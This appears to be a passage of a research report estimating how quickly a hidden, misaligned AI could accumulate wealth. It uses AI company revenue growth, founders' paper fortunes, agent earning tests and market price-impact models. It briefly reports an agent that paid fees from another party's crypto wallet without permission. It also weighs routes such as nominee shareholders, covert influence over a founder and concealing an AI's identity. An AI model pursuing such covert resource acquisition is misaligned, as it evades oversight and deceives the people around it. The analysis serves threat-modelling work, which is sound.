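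There is little evidence of AI agents earning money from online work. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. Even at $1 an hour, a week of computing would have cost $168. Qu and colleagues also note that few tests measure both revenue and running costs, which makes it hard to tell whether any agent could cover its own costs.

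An agent might take money instead of earning it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had paid fees from someone else's test-network cryptocurrency wallet without permission (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens had little real-world value, so the incident is evidence that an agent may take funds, but not of how fast it could earn them.

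### Why a return on $500 says little about $5 million

Opus 5's simulated profit of $10,682 is a return of about 2,100 per cent on $500. Even the strong human strategy makes only about $62,500 from one machine, which is 1.25 per cent of $5 million. To earn Opus 5's return on $5 million, a profit of $107 million, an AI would need to start 10,000 machines with $500 each, and every machine would need a good site and someone to refill it.

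The percentage is so high because most of the profit is pay for work. Someone who buys a $500 lawnmower and earns $11,000 with it in a year makes a similar return, but buying 10,000 lawnmowers wouldn't bring in 10,000 times as much. An AI could copy itself to supply the extra labour, but it would still need more customers. At $150 an attempt, $5 million would pay for attempts at about 33,000 freelance jobs, about 140 times as many as the Remote Labor Index contains. Trading scales more easily because a trader can put more money into the same position, but only until the orders start to move the price.

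A poor return on a small sum can also be misleading, because some costs barely grow with the budget. Luna's $20,000 computing bill was a fifth of its starting money, but the same bill would be only 0.4 per cent of $5 million.

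## How fast have the fastest-growing companies grown?

None of the agents in these tests handled more than about $100,000, so evidence about growth beyond that has to come from human-run companies. Two AI companies, Anthropic and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, recently doubled their revenue about every three months until it had grown roughly a thousandfold. At that rate, growing from $1,000 to $1 billion would take four to six years. But revenue is not the same as wealth, and by September 2026 Anthropic had made an operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) in only one quarter.

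### Anthropic's revenue since 2023

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document in which a company must publish its accounts before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion in the same period of 2025.

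If revenue grows by a factor g in twelve months, it doubles log₂ g times, so the doubling time in months is

12 / log₂ g

Between 2023 and 2024, revenue grew by a factor of g = 386/41, or 9.4. The base-2 logarithm of 9.4 is 3.24, so revenue doubled 3.24 times in twelve months, or once every 3.7 months. The table uses the same calculation for later periods, with three months instead of twelve for single quarters. The third-quarter figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which gives revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter.

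| Periods compared | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 9.4 | 3.7 months |
| 2024 and 2025 | 11.9 | 3.4 months |
| First half of 2025 and first half of 2026 | 14.0 | 3.2 months |
| First and second quarters of 2026 | 2.4 | 2.3 months |
| Second and third quarters of 2026 | 1.5 | 5.4 months |

Anthropic's revenue growth sped up until the middle of 2026, even though each doubling required twice as much new revenue as the one before. In the twelve months to September 2026, the company earned about $35 billion in revenue, about 860 times as much as in 2023.

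The quarterly figures vary much more than the yearly ones. At the second quarter's growth rate of 144 per cent, a millionfold rise would take just under four years, and at the third quarter's 47 per cent it would take nine. Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent in the third quarter.

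The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' and expects growth to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. A company nearing the limit of its market would slow down in much the same way, and one quarter of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Run rates and revenue

Private companies rarely publish full accounts. They usually announce either a run rate, which covers all recent sales, or annual recurring revenue (ARR), which counts only the yearly value of current subscriptions. Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding 13 times its last 28 days of usage-based sales to 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that cites a person familiar with the matter (quoted in Willison, 2026).

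For a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than the revenue of the past year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice its revenue of $4.6 billion for that year. Both numbers can be right, because most of the year's sales took place when the company was much smaller. If a run rate grows steadily from R₀ to R₁ over a year, the revenue for that year is

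(R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁/R₀)

Futurum Group puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December. Applying the formula to these run rates gives 2024 revenue of $374 million, compared with $386 million in the S-1.

Anthropic's later run rates also held up well. In the summer of 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* warned that the $65 billion figure came from a single source, reflected the company's strongest recent month and appeared ahead of a share sale. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic's run rates therefore reflected its current sales accurately, but other companies' figures may be less reliable.

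A run rate also assumes that customers will keep spending at last month's rate. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on usage, and that many customers had made no long-term commitment. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. If one of them left, the run rate would drop at once, but revenue over the past twelve months would not change.

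Companies can also count the same sale differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would be 6 to 10 per cent lower if it counted only its own share.

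This fits the 2025 accounts. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that Anthropic paid cloud platforms about $351 million in fees that year, or 7.7 per cent of its revenue. The choice of method affects comparisons of size but hardly changes growth rates, because the doubling time is the same either way as long as the fees stay at the same share of revenue.

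### Cursor, OpenAI and Snowflake

Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, grew even faster than Anthropic for a time. Walker (2025), in *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years*, calls its growth unprecedented in the history of technology companies. Its revenue rose from $1 million to $1 billion in two years, doubling every 2.4 months on average. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Expands AI Push With $60 Billion Acquisition* gives annualised revenue of $2 billion in February 2026, $3 billion in late April and over $4 billion towards the end of May. The last doubling took about three months, so Cursor's growth had slowed only slightly.

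| Company | Growth in revenue | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $1 million to $1 billion, annualised | 2 years | 2.4 months |
| Cursor | $2 billion to $4 billion, annualised | about 3 months | about 3 months |
| Anthropic | $41 million to $35 billion, over 12 months | 2.75 years | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion to $12 billion (expected), over 12 months | 1 year | 7 months |
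| Snowflake | $1 billion to $2 billion, annualised | 18 months | 18 months |

Cursor's figures are less certain than Anthropic's. Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion* put Cursor's yearly revenue from business customers at only about $2.6 billion in June 2026. The two sources' figures may cover different sets of customers, since Cursor also sells to individual developers.

The two years also leave out the time Cursor needed to earn its first million. Techzine dates Cursor's founding to 2022, so the company took three to four years to reach $1 billion. An AI starting with nothing would also have to find a product and its first customers before it could grow nearly this fast.

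OpenAI has been larger than Cursor throughout but has grown more slowly. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and expected more than $12 billion in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue later doubled in eight or nine months, from an expected $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in September 2026.

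Before the AI boom, even very successful software companies grew far more slowly. Snowflake, which sells cloud data services, took six quarters to go from a run rate of $1 billion to $2 billion, according to Silicon UK. Anthropic did so in under four months in early 2025 and had reached $3 billion by the end of May. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* quotes Alex Clayton of the investment firm Meritech as saying he had looked at the stock-market listings of more than 200 software companies and had never seen such growth.

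Cursor and Anthropic are not independent cases, however. Cursor relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, so some of what its customers paid became Anthropic's revenue. Both companies also benefited from the same surge in demand for AI that writes code.

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied Cursor but also sold competing coding tools. The Decoder suggests that this competition made Cursor more willing to sell itself to SpaceX, which completed the purchase in August 2026. An AI that built a business on rented models could also face competition from its supplier, which would be well placed to copy any product that sold well.

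### What Anthropic's growth cost

Anthropic spent more than it earned in every period in the table below. Operating costs are revenue plus operating losses, both as reported by Financial Express.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4,585 million | $16,286 million |
| Operating costs | $592 million | $3,366 million | $12,645 million | $16,979 million |
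| Operating loss | $551 million | $2,980 million | $8,060 million | $693 million |
| Cost per dollar of revenue | $14.44 | $8.72 | $2.76 | $1.04 |

Anthropic's losses add up to $12.3 billion, on total revenue of $21.3 billion. The 2025 loss includes a legal settlement of $1.5 billion, but the company would have lost more than $6 billion that year without it. Overall, Anthropic's growth did not come from reinvested profit, and a company with the same sales and costs but no investors would have gone bankrupt in 2023. The formulas for compound growth describe an actor that pays for its growth from its own earnings, so it would be a mistake to use Anthropic's doubling time of three to four months in them.

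Anthropic's net losses are far larger than its operating losses, mostly because of an accounting effect. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion reflects the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the value of what it owes the lenders also rises, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash.

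As thezvi points out, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion. That is less than its operating losses, partly because some costs, such as shares given to employees, don't require cash.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. CNN Chile reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. The short-term computing power cost much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. An AI that had to hide its identity could hardly sign a multi-year contract, so it would probably always have to pay the higher price.

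Spending is a better guide than revenue to how many resources a company controls. Anthropic's operating costs rose 5.7-fold from 2023 to 2024, 3.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, and about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. At these rates, spending doubles every five to six months and would grow a millionfold in eight to ten years. Revenue grew faster because it started from almost nothing and was catching up with costs that were already large.

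### Could an AI grow faster than these companies?

Cursor and Anthropic needed two to three months to double their revenue, and a misaligned AI working in secret would lack many of their advantages. That is a reason to expect it to grow more slowly, though their growth rate may not be an upper bound. Anthropic trades legally and can advertise to anyone. Nearly half of its sales in 2025 came through the marketplaces of Amazon and Google, where a seller without a legal identity could hardly get a listing. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September 2026, and a large company would normally want to know who is behind a supplier before paying it that much. Anthropic also had investors willing to cover its losses.

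On the other hand, an AI can copy itself instead of hiring. If hiring was what held Anthropic back, an AI could grow faster.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that hiring was not the main constraint on its growth. Over the year to September 2026, its trailing twelve-month revenue rose about 13-fold while its staff grew only 2.7-fold, to about 5,300, so revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. In September, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code, so Anthropic's growth already includes some of the benefit that an AI could expect from copying itself. Management may still have slowed the company down in ways that these figures don't measure, for example by delaying decisions.

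Computing power was a clearer constraint. Franzen reports that Anthropic at times wanted more than cloud providers were willing to supply, and Techzine reports that a shortage restricted Cursor's training of its own models. Copying an AI does not remove this constraint, because every copy needs computing power to run.

An AI that grew only by copying itself might grow more slowly than Anthropic did. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on computing and infrastructure as a year earlier, while its revenue was 13 times as high. Each dollar of computing brought in three times as much revenue, probably because the models had improved and customers had found more uses for them. An AI whose abilities stayed the same couldn't count on that increase. If its revenue grew only as fast as Anthropic's spending on computing, it would double every 5.7 months.

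Some evidence does point to faster growth, because the fastest known growth rates have risen a great deal in a short time. When Clayton made his comparison in 2025, he was impressed that Anthropic's run rate had tripled in five months. It more than quintupled in the first five months of 2026, from about $9 billion to $47 billion. Anthropic hadn't expected this either. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported in November 2025 that the company was planning for revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026, and it passed that figure by the end of June. The growth rates of software companies before the AI boom would have been far too low as an upper bound.

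A new business can also grow much faster when it has a strong product and customers from the start. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch. If it had started from $1 million, its revenue would have doubled every 18 days. But Claude Code could draw on Anthropic's models, reputation and existing customers, and some of its users would otherwise have paid for Claude in another form. An AI could match this growth only if it had something equally sought after and a way to sell it to many people.

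The companies' growth rates are therefore a reasonable upper limit for a hidden AI that sells the same kind of work as everyone else. An AI with abilities nobody else can offer could grow faster, and the limit doesn't apply to theft, which needs no customers.

### Record holders are the winners of many attempts

An AI would be unlikely to grow as fast as Cursor, even if it could in principle. Investors have backed many thousands of start-ups, and Cursor and Anthropic are well known because they grew faster than nearly all the others. Clayton's comparison group was also made up of unusually successful companies, since most start-ups never reach the stock market.

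Chance alone can make a company grow very fast when enough companies try. Suppose 10,000 start-ups typically double their revenue in a year, and luck makes about two-thirds of them grow by a factor of 1.2 to 3.3. If the logarithms of their growth factors follow a bell curve, the luckiest company would grow about 14-fold, as fast as Anthropic did in the year to mid-2026.

Luck of this kind doesn't usually last, though. If each year's luck is independent of the last, the fastest-growing of the 10,000 companies will grow about 60-fold over two years. Anthropic grew 112-fold from 2023 to 2025, and then kept growing. The assumptions are only illustrative, but several years of such growth suggest a lasting advantage, such as a better product. Few people could have said in 2023 which companies would have that advantage, which makes this success hard to copy.

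An AI with many copies might get around the problem by starting thousands of businesses and putting more money into the ones that grew, but it would also have to pay for the failures. If it put the same amount into each business, and the successes grew a thousandfold while the rest lost everything, it would break even if one business in 1,000 succeeded. If only one in 10,000 succeeded, it would lose 90 per cent of its money.

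## How quickly have the largest personal fortunes been built?

A few company founders have gone from almost nothing to a billion dollars in two to three years. Their wealth came from shares in their companies, which investors suddenly valued much more highly, and little of it is known to have become cash. Nobody seems to have made a billion dollars that fast by trading a small sum of their own. A misaligned AI would struggle to copy the founders because it can't legally own shares and would have to rely on somebody else to hold them.

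| Founder | Start | First billion | Time taken | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabian Hedin, Lovable | launch in about November 2024 | by November 2026 | two years at most | stake in a private company |
| Three founders of Mercor | 2023 | October 2025 | under three years | funding round at $10 billion |
| Four founders of Cursor | 2022 | late 2025 | three to four years | funding round at $27 billion |
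| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2004 | 2008 | about four years | stake in a private company |
| Seven founders of Anthropic | January 2021 | March 2025 | just over four years | funding round at $61.5 billion |
| Shayne Coplan, Polymarket | 2020 | October 2025 | about five years | stake in a private company |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | 2016 | 2021 | about five years | funding round at $7.3 billion |

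Lovable is a Swedish company whose software builds apps from written instructions. Ámbito's *Ranking* reports that investors valued it at $1.8 billion in July 2025, eight months after its launch. Mint's *22-year-old Surya Midha tops list of 10 youngest self-made AI billionaires*, which draws on Forbes' 2026 list, puts Hedin's fortune at $1.6 billion. The eight months exclude the time he and his colleagues spent building the product before launch, so Mercor may be the fairer record.

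Mercor hires professionals to help AI companies train and test their models. It reached a revenue run rate of $1 million in nine months, and investors valued it at $10 billion two years later, according to Fortune (2025). The dates for Cursor, Scale AI and Coplan come from Financial Express' *AI is churning out billionaires like never before*, and those for Anthropic from IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes*. Zuckerberg first appeared on Forbes' list at 23, according to KTVU's *From Bay Area high school friends to world's youngest self-made billionaires*.

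Someone who started with $1,000 would have to double it every seven weeks to have $1 billion in under three years, as Mercor's founders did. That is faster than Cursor's revenue ever grew. But much of the founders' wealth appeared on the few days when investors agreed on a new price for the company, rather than through twenty steady doublings.

### Why a stake can grow faster than the business

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. In a standard textbook formula, a company is worth

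V = P / (d − g)

where P is next year's profit, d is the yearly return that investors demand, and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow from then on. Suppose that P is $100 million and d is 12 per cent. If investors expect profits to grow by 2 per cent a year, the company is worth $1 billion. If they come to expect 7 per cent, it is worth $2 billion, although it hasn't earned an extra dollar. The formula doesn't suit a start-up that loses money, but expectations matter even more there because all the profits lie in the future.

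A funding round sets a new price for a company based on what investors now expect of it. When investors put $350 million into Mercor at a valuation of $10 billion, each founder owned roughly 22 per cent of the company, according to a Forbes estimate reprinted by Pakistan Link, so each stake was worth about $2.2 billion.

A private company's valuation can rise several-fold between funding rounds. AfterQuery, which sells training data for AI, went from a valuation of $300 million to a reported $3.2 billion in five months, doubling about every six weeks on average. The valuation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek rose from about $10 billion in April 2026 to $50 billion in June, according to Nairametrics' *DeepSeek’s Lian Wenfeng’s networth hits $36billion, becomes world’s richest AI startup founder* (2026). That increase raised Bloomberg's estimate of founder Liang Wenfeng's fortune from $16.7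 billion to $36 billion.

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to work through one stake in detail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held 240,637,980 shares before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In the funding round that spring, investors paid $589.01 for each preferred share, a class of share with extra rights. Each of these now converts into ten ordinary shares, which makes the equivalent price $58.90, as Financial Express' *How much will Anthropic's 7 co-founders each pocket* explains. Amodei's stake was therefore worth

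240,637,980 × $58.90 = $14.2 billion

Investors in an earlier round had paid $259.14 per preferred share, or $25.91 after the same adjustment, according to the share marketplace Forge Global. At that price, the same holding would have been worth $6.2 billion. Amodei didn't need to buy more shares or receive any profit to gain the other $8 billion.

The value of the stake then changed by billions of dollars within a day. Amodei sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, for about $280 million, and kept 237.3 million. Mint's *Anthropic IPO jackpot! CEO Dario Amodei's 237.3 million shares at $83 apiece* calculates that the shares he kept were worth $19.7 billion at the offering price of $83 and $26.5 billion at the opening price of $111.50. By the close, at $97.17, they were worth $23.1 billion, a paper loss of $3.4 billion since the opening.

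Over longer periods, the business can grow faster than the founder's stake. Bloomberg estimated that each Anthropic founder was worth just over $1.2 billion in March 2025 and about $24 billion after the listing 20 months later, a doubling every 4.6 months. Anthropic's revenue grew faster, doubling every 3.2 months in the year to mid-2026.

Revaluation helps most at the start, when a company has hardly any revenue but investors expect a lot of it. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, was six months old when it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone who owned 8.4 per cent of the company was a billionaire on paper before it had a large business.

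Some startups reached such valuations just as quickly before the AI boom. Pacaso, which sells shares in holiday homes, was valued at $1 billion five months after it launched in October 2020. These valuations depend on investors' enthusiasm, which may not last. Hopin, a platform for online events, was valued at $2.1 billion eight months after its launch in 2020, and later at about $7.75 billion. It lost much of its business when people went back to meeting in person. In 2023, RingCentral bought Hopin's events business for $15 million, plus up to $35 million if certain conditions were met.

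An AI that wanted to get rich this way would need to be in an industry that excited investors, and to sell before they lost interest.

### How much of the money was cash?

According to Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, each of Anthropic's founders sold about $280 million of shares in the listing. That is slightly more than 1 per cent of the $24 billion that each is thought to have. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had also taken part in two earlier tender offers, which let shareholders sell before a listing. Restrictions stop the founders from selling the rest for up to a year.

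It is usually hard to tell how much of a private company its founders have sold, or even how much they own. In May 2026, Bloomberg estimated that each Anthropic founder owned less than 1 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $8 billion, according to Financial Express' *$965bn valuation fuels $8bn net worth*. The share counts the company later published put each stake at about $14 billion at the same round's price. Estimates of Liang's fortune differ even more. Forbes puts it at $11.5 billion, less than a third of Bloomberg's figure, according to Financial Express' *Richest AI founder isn’t Sam Altman or Dario Amodei*. The dates in the table could therefore be wrong by a funding round or more.

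The price in a funding round may also overstate what a founder could get for their shares. A market analyst quoted by Mint points out that investors in private rounds often buy preferred shares, while founders hold ordinary ones, and that founders have to pay to exercise their options. But in Anthropic's case, the market price was higher than the private one.

Founders can still direct a lot of money without selling their own shares, because what investors pay for new shares goes to the company. Anthropic's seven founders together own only about 9 per cent of the company, but Founder LLC, which they control, holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. They still don't have complete control, because a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

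### Trading, exchanges and tokens

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner launched in 2024, has had the fastest recent rise in trading. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that he raised $100 million and turned it into $40 billion.

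Trading profits probably account for only part of that 400-fold increase. Hindustan Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?* cites a Financial Times figure that the fund had returned about 439 per cent by the end of June 2026. A return of that size multiplies money by 5.4, so the fund would have needed about $7.4 billion to start with to reach $40 billion. Even if the figure covers only the first half of 2026, $100 million probably could not have become $7.4 billion by the end of 2025 without a great deal of new money from investors.

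Most of the fund's assets belonged to those investors, and no verified figure exists for Aschenbrenner's own wealth. Hedge fund managers commonly keep about a fifth of the profits, so a fund has to make $5 billion for its managers to earn $1 billion. Aschenbrenner may have become a billionaire on paper within two years by investing mostly other people's money, but he may not have remained one. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that in July the fund fell to 67 per cent below its June high and had to sell about $16 billion of shares in a single trade.

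Liang's career is a better guide to how long it takes to build a lasting trading fortune. He started his first investment firm in 2013 and co-founded the trading firm High-Flyer in 2016. In June 2026 he put $3 billion of his own into DeepSeek's funding round, so by then he could spend or borrow at least that much. A trader without outside investors would need a far higher return than the Medallion fund's to match Mercor's founders, and there is no well-known case of anyone achieving that in ordinary markets.

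Exchange owners, by contrast, profit from other people's trades. Coplan's fortune is a stake in Polymarket, where people bet on future events, so it grew as the company's valuation rose, like the other founders' fortunes. Digital tokens can also make their issuers rich on paper within a few years. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which rested partly on tokens, collapsed when his exchange FTX went bankrupt in late 2022.

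### Who would hold an AI's shares?

Revaluation is the fastest of these routes, but it depends on legal ownership. If Mercor tried to cancel a founder's shares, the founder could sue. An AI would need a person or company to hold its shares, and if that holder decided to keep them, the AI couldn't go to court. The AI could hardly complain in public either, since that would reveal what it had been doing.

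The AI could pay the holder to stay loyal, but the price would rise with the value of the stake. If it paid $1 million a year and the holder discounted future income at 10 per cent a year, a lifetime of payments would be worth about $10 million to the holder. A holder who cared only about money would stay loyal while the stake was worth $5 million, but would gain more by keeping the stake for themselves once a funding round had raised its value to $50 million. If the stake were as large as a Mercor founder's, the AI would have to pay $220 million a year, and the holder probably could not sell enough shares to fund the payments.

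So the sudden gains that make this route fast also make betrayal more tempting. The calculation leaves out fear, loyalty and the risk of prison, any of which could change what a holder does.

An AI would be in a stronger position if the company couldn't operate without it, because anyone who held shares for the AI and then cut it off would be left with shares in a failing business. This protection would weaken as the company hired staff or became able to replace the AI with a rented model. The AI could also divide its shares among many holders, so that each could take only a small part, but each additional holder might talk to the police.

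Investors also have to trust the people they back. Murati and Anthropic's founders had held senior positions or done well-known research at OpenAI before they raised billions. An AI working in secret would have to find a human with a similar reputation to act as founder. Someone like that could probably raise money without the AI, and would have little reason to follow its orders.

It might be easier for an AI to influence a real founder than to hire someone to pose as one. A founder who trusted the AI's advice could spend the company's money as it suggested, and the AI would not need anyone to hold shares for it. But it would have this influence only while the founder agreed with it.

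An AI could also avoid investors. Edwin Chen built the data company Surge AI without traditional venture capital and still owns more than 75 per cent of it, according to Financial Express' *From Edwin Chen to Aravind Srinivas*. Forbes estimates his fortune at $18 billion. If a hidden AI did the same, fewer people would ask who was behind the company, although someone would still have to own it on paper. However, a high valuation is of little use to an owner who can't sell shares or borrow against them, so the AI could spend only what the company earned.

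## How much money can one market yield?

An AI that grows from its own earnings will eventually reach the limit of what its market can yield, and in many markets this happens early. A trader who correctly predicts that a moderately traded stock will rise by half a per cent may be able to make only about $10,000 from it, however much money they have. The best trading fund on record appears to make several billion dollars a year. At that rate, it would take about 150 years to make $1 trillion.

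### Why large orders cost more than small ones

A trader who buys a stock takes the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more for the rest. Large investors therefore split a big purchase or sale into many small orders and spread them over hours or days. Researchers call the whole package a metaorder. Its price impact is the average amount by which it moves the price, and Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, give the usual formula:

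I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the total volume traded in a day, σ is the daily volatility, and Y is a constant of about 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far, so its total cost is eight times as high.

Only the last share costs the full impact. The price climbs along a square-root curve while the trader is buying, so the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final impact. If the trader correctly expects the price to rise by a fraction g, the profit is

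Q × (g − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V))

Suppose an AI predicts a gain of 0.5 per cent in a stock that trades $100 million a day, and Yσ is 2 per cent. It should keep buying until the last share costs 0.5 per cent extra, which happens when √(Q/V) is a quarter. The best order is therefore a sixteenth of the day's trading, or $6.25 million. The average extra cost is 0.33 per cent, which leaves a profit of about $10,400.

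| Order | Final impact | Average extra cost | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.06% | 0.04% | $458 | 0.46% |
| $1 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $3,667 | 0.37% |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | 0.33% | $10,417 | 0.17% |
| $12.5 million | 0.71% | 0.47% | $3,574 | 0.03% |
| $14.1 million | 0.75% | 0.50% | none | 0% |

An AI with $1 billion would place the same $6.25 million order as an AI with $6.25 million, and would have to find another use for the rest.

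The table counts only the cost of buying. Selling also has a cost, because it pushes the price down just as buying pushes it up. If the impact of the purchase has faded by the time of the sale, and the sale costs as much as the purchase did, the best order shrinks to $1.56 million and the profit falls to about $2,600.

Even without selling costs, the limit would soon make the money grow linearly instead of exponentially. Suppose the AI could make the same correct prediction about this stock every trading day, which would be extraordinary. It would double $100,000 in about seven months. Once it had $6.25 million, it would earn a flat $10,400 a day, so the next doubling would take 2.4 years and the one after that almost five.

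Better predictions would help it more than extra money. The largest possible profit is

Vg³ / 3(Yσ)²

so it grows with the cube of the predicted gain. A prediction of 0.25 per cent is worth only $1,300 in this stock, while a prediction of 1 per cent is worth about $83,000. But to earn the $83,000, the AI would have to buy a quarter of the day's volume, and the formula may not hold for orders that large.

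### How far the square-root law holds

Most early studies of price impact used the trading records of particular investors, who might not be typical. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses data on every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. It treats each unbroken run of purchases, or of sales, by one trader on one day as a metaorder, and estimates which power of a metaorder's size best fits its price impact.

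The exponent averaged 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. Sato and Kanazawa also measured 0.489 in simulated prices that followed the square root exactly, so the small gap probably comes from their method. For 1,293 active traders measured individually, the average was 0.493.

Their average for Y was 0.84, but they measured volatility as the gap between a day's highest and lowest price. For a price that moves at random, this gap averages about 1.6 times the standard deviation, so Y would be about 1.3 if σ were the standard deviation. The 2 per cent in the worked example would then correspond to a stock with a daily volatility of about 1.5 per cent.

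Evidence from other markets is less exact but similar. Sato and Kanazawa list earlier studies that found exponents from 0.4 to 0.7, including 0.5 for Bitcoin. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found that the square-root law held for Apple's shares, using only the public record of anonymous orders.

According to Bouchaud and colleagues, researchers typically observe the law for orders of up to about a tenth of the daily volume, so the last two rows of the table are slightly outside its range. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the law holds only if the trader buys neither too fast nor too slowly. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that impact is closer to proportional to size for very small orders, below about 0.05 per cent of the volume. In the example, orders under $50,000 are therefore cheaper than the formula suggests,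 and an AI with a few thousand dollars can mostly ignore price impact.

A larger trader can't avoid the cost just by trading more slowly. Bouchaud and colleagues compare two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1 per cent of market trading while it runs and the other 1 per cent. The slower order takes ten times as long, but both have about the same impact. Dividing the order among many copies of an AI probably wouldn't help, because they would all push the price in the same direction.

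Researchers still disagree about why the square-root law holds, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes. Bonart proposes that other traders learn the pattern of each participant's orders and adjust until prices are unpredictable again. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt that traders in an anonymous market could recognise who is behind each order. They also point out that, on one reading of Bonart's theory, rare, isolated orders shouldn't follow the law. This would matter to an AI that made a few big trades and then stopped trading. However, the prediction doesn't seem to agree with trading data from Capital Fund Management, the hedge fund where the three researchers work.

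### Why the Medallion fund stays small

The best-known case of a strategy with limited capacity is Renaissance's Medallion fund, which returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees. According to Fortune (2024), its founder Jim Simons believed that the fund's algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. He stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005, though Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) dates their removal to 2006. The fund also paid out its profits every year, which kept it at around $10 billion.

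Simons may also have removed outsiders so that Renaissance's employees could keep all the profits. But that doesn't explain why the fund also paid out the employees' own profits. If it could have earned anything like 66 per cent on a larger sum, the employees would have done much better to leave their money in.

At Medallion's compound rate of 63.3 per cent a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.3 trillion in ten years. A fund that stays at $10 billion and earns 66 per cent a year instead makes $6.6 billion a year before fees, and that income grows only if the fund's capacity does.

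Medallion's percentage returns are therefore a poor guide to how fast a large fortune could grow. Morningstar calculated that $10,000 would have become about $100 million over the fund's first 29 years, but only if an investor could have reinvested the profits that the fund was paying out. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, also question whether compounding the yearly returns is correct. An AI with $1,000 would be far enough below the size limit that it could in principle compound at Medallion's rate for many years, but an AI with $10 billion could not.

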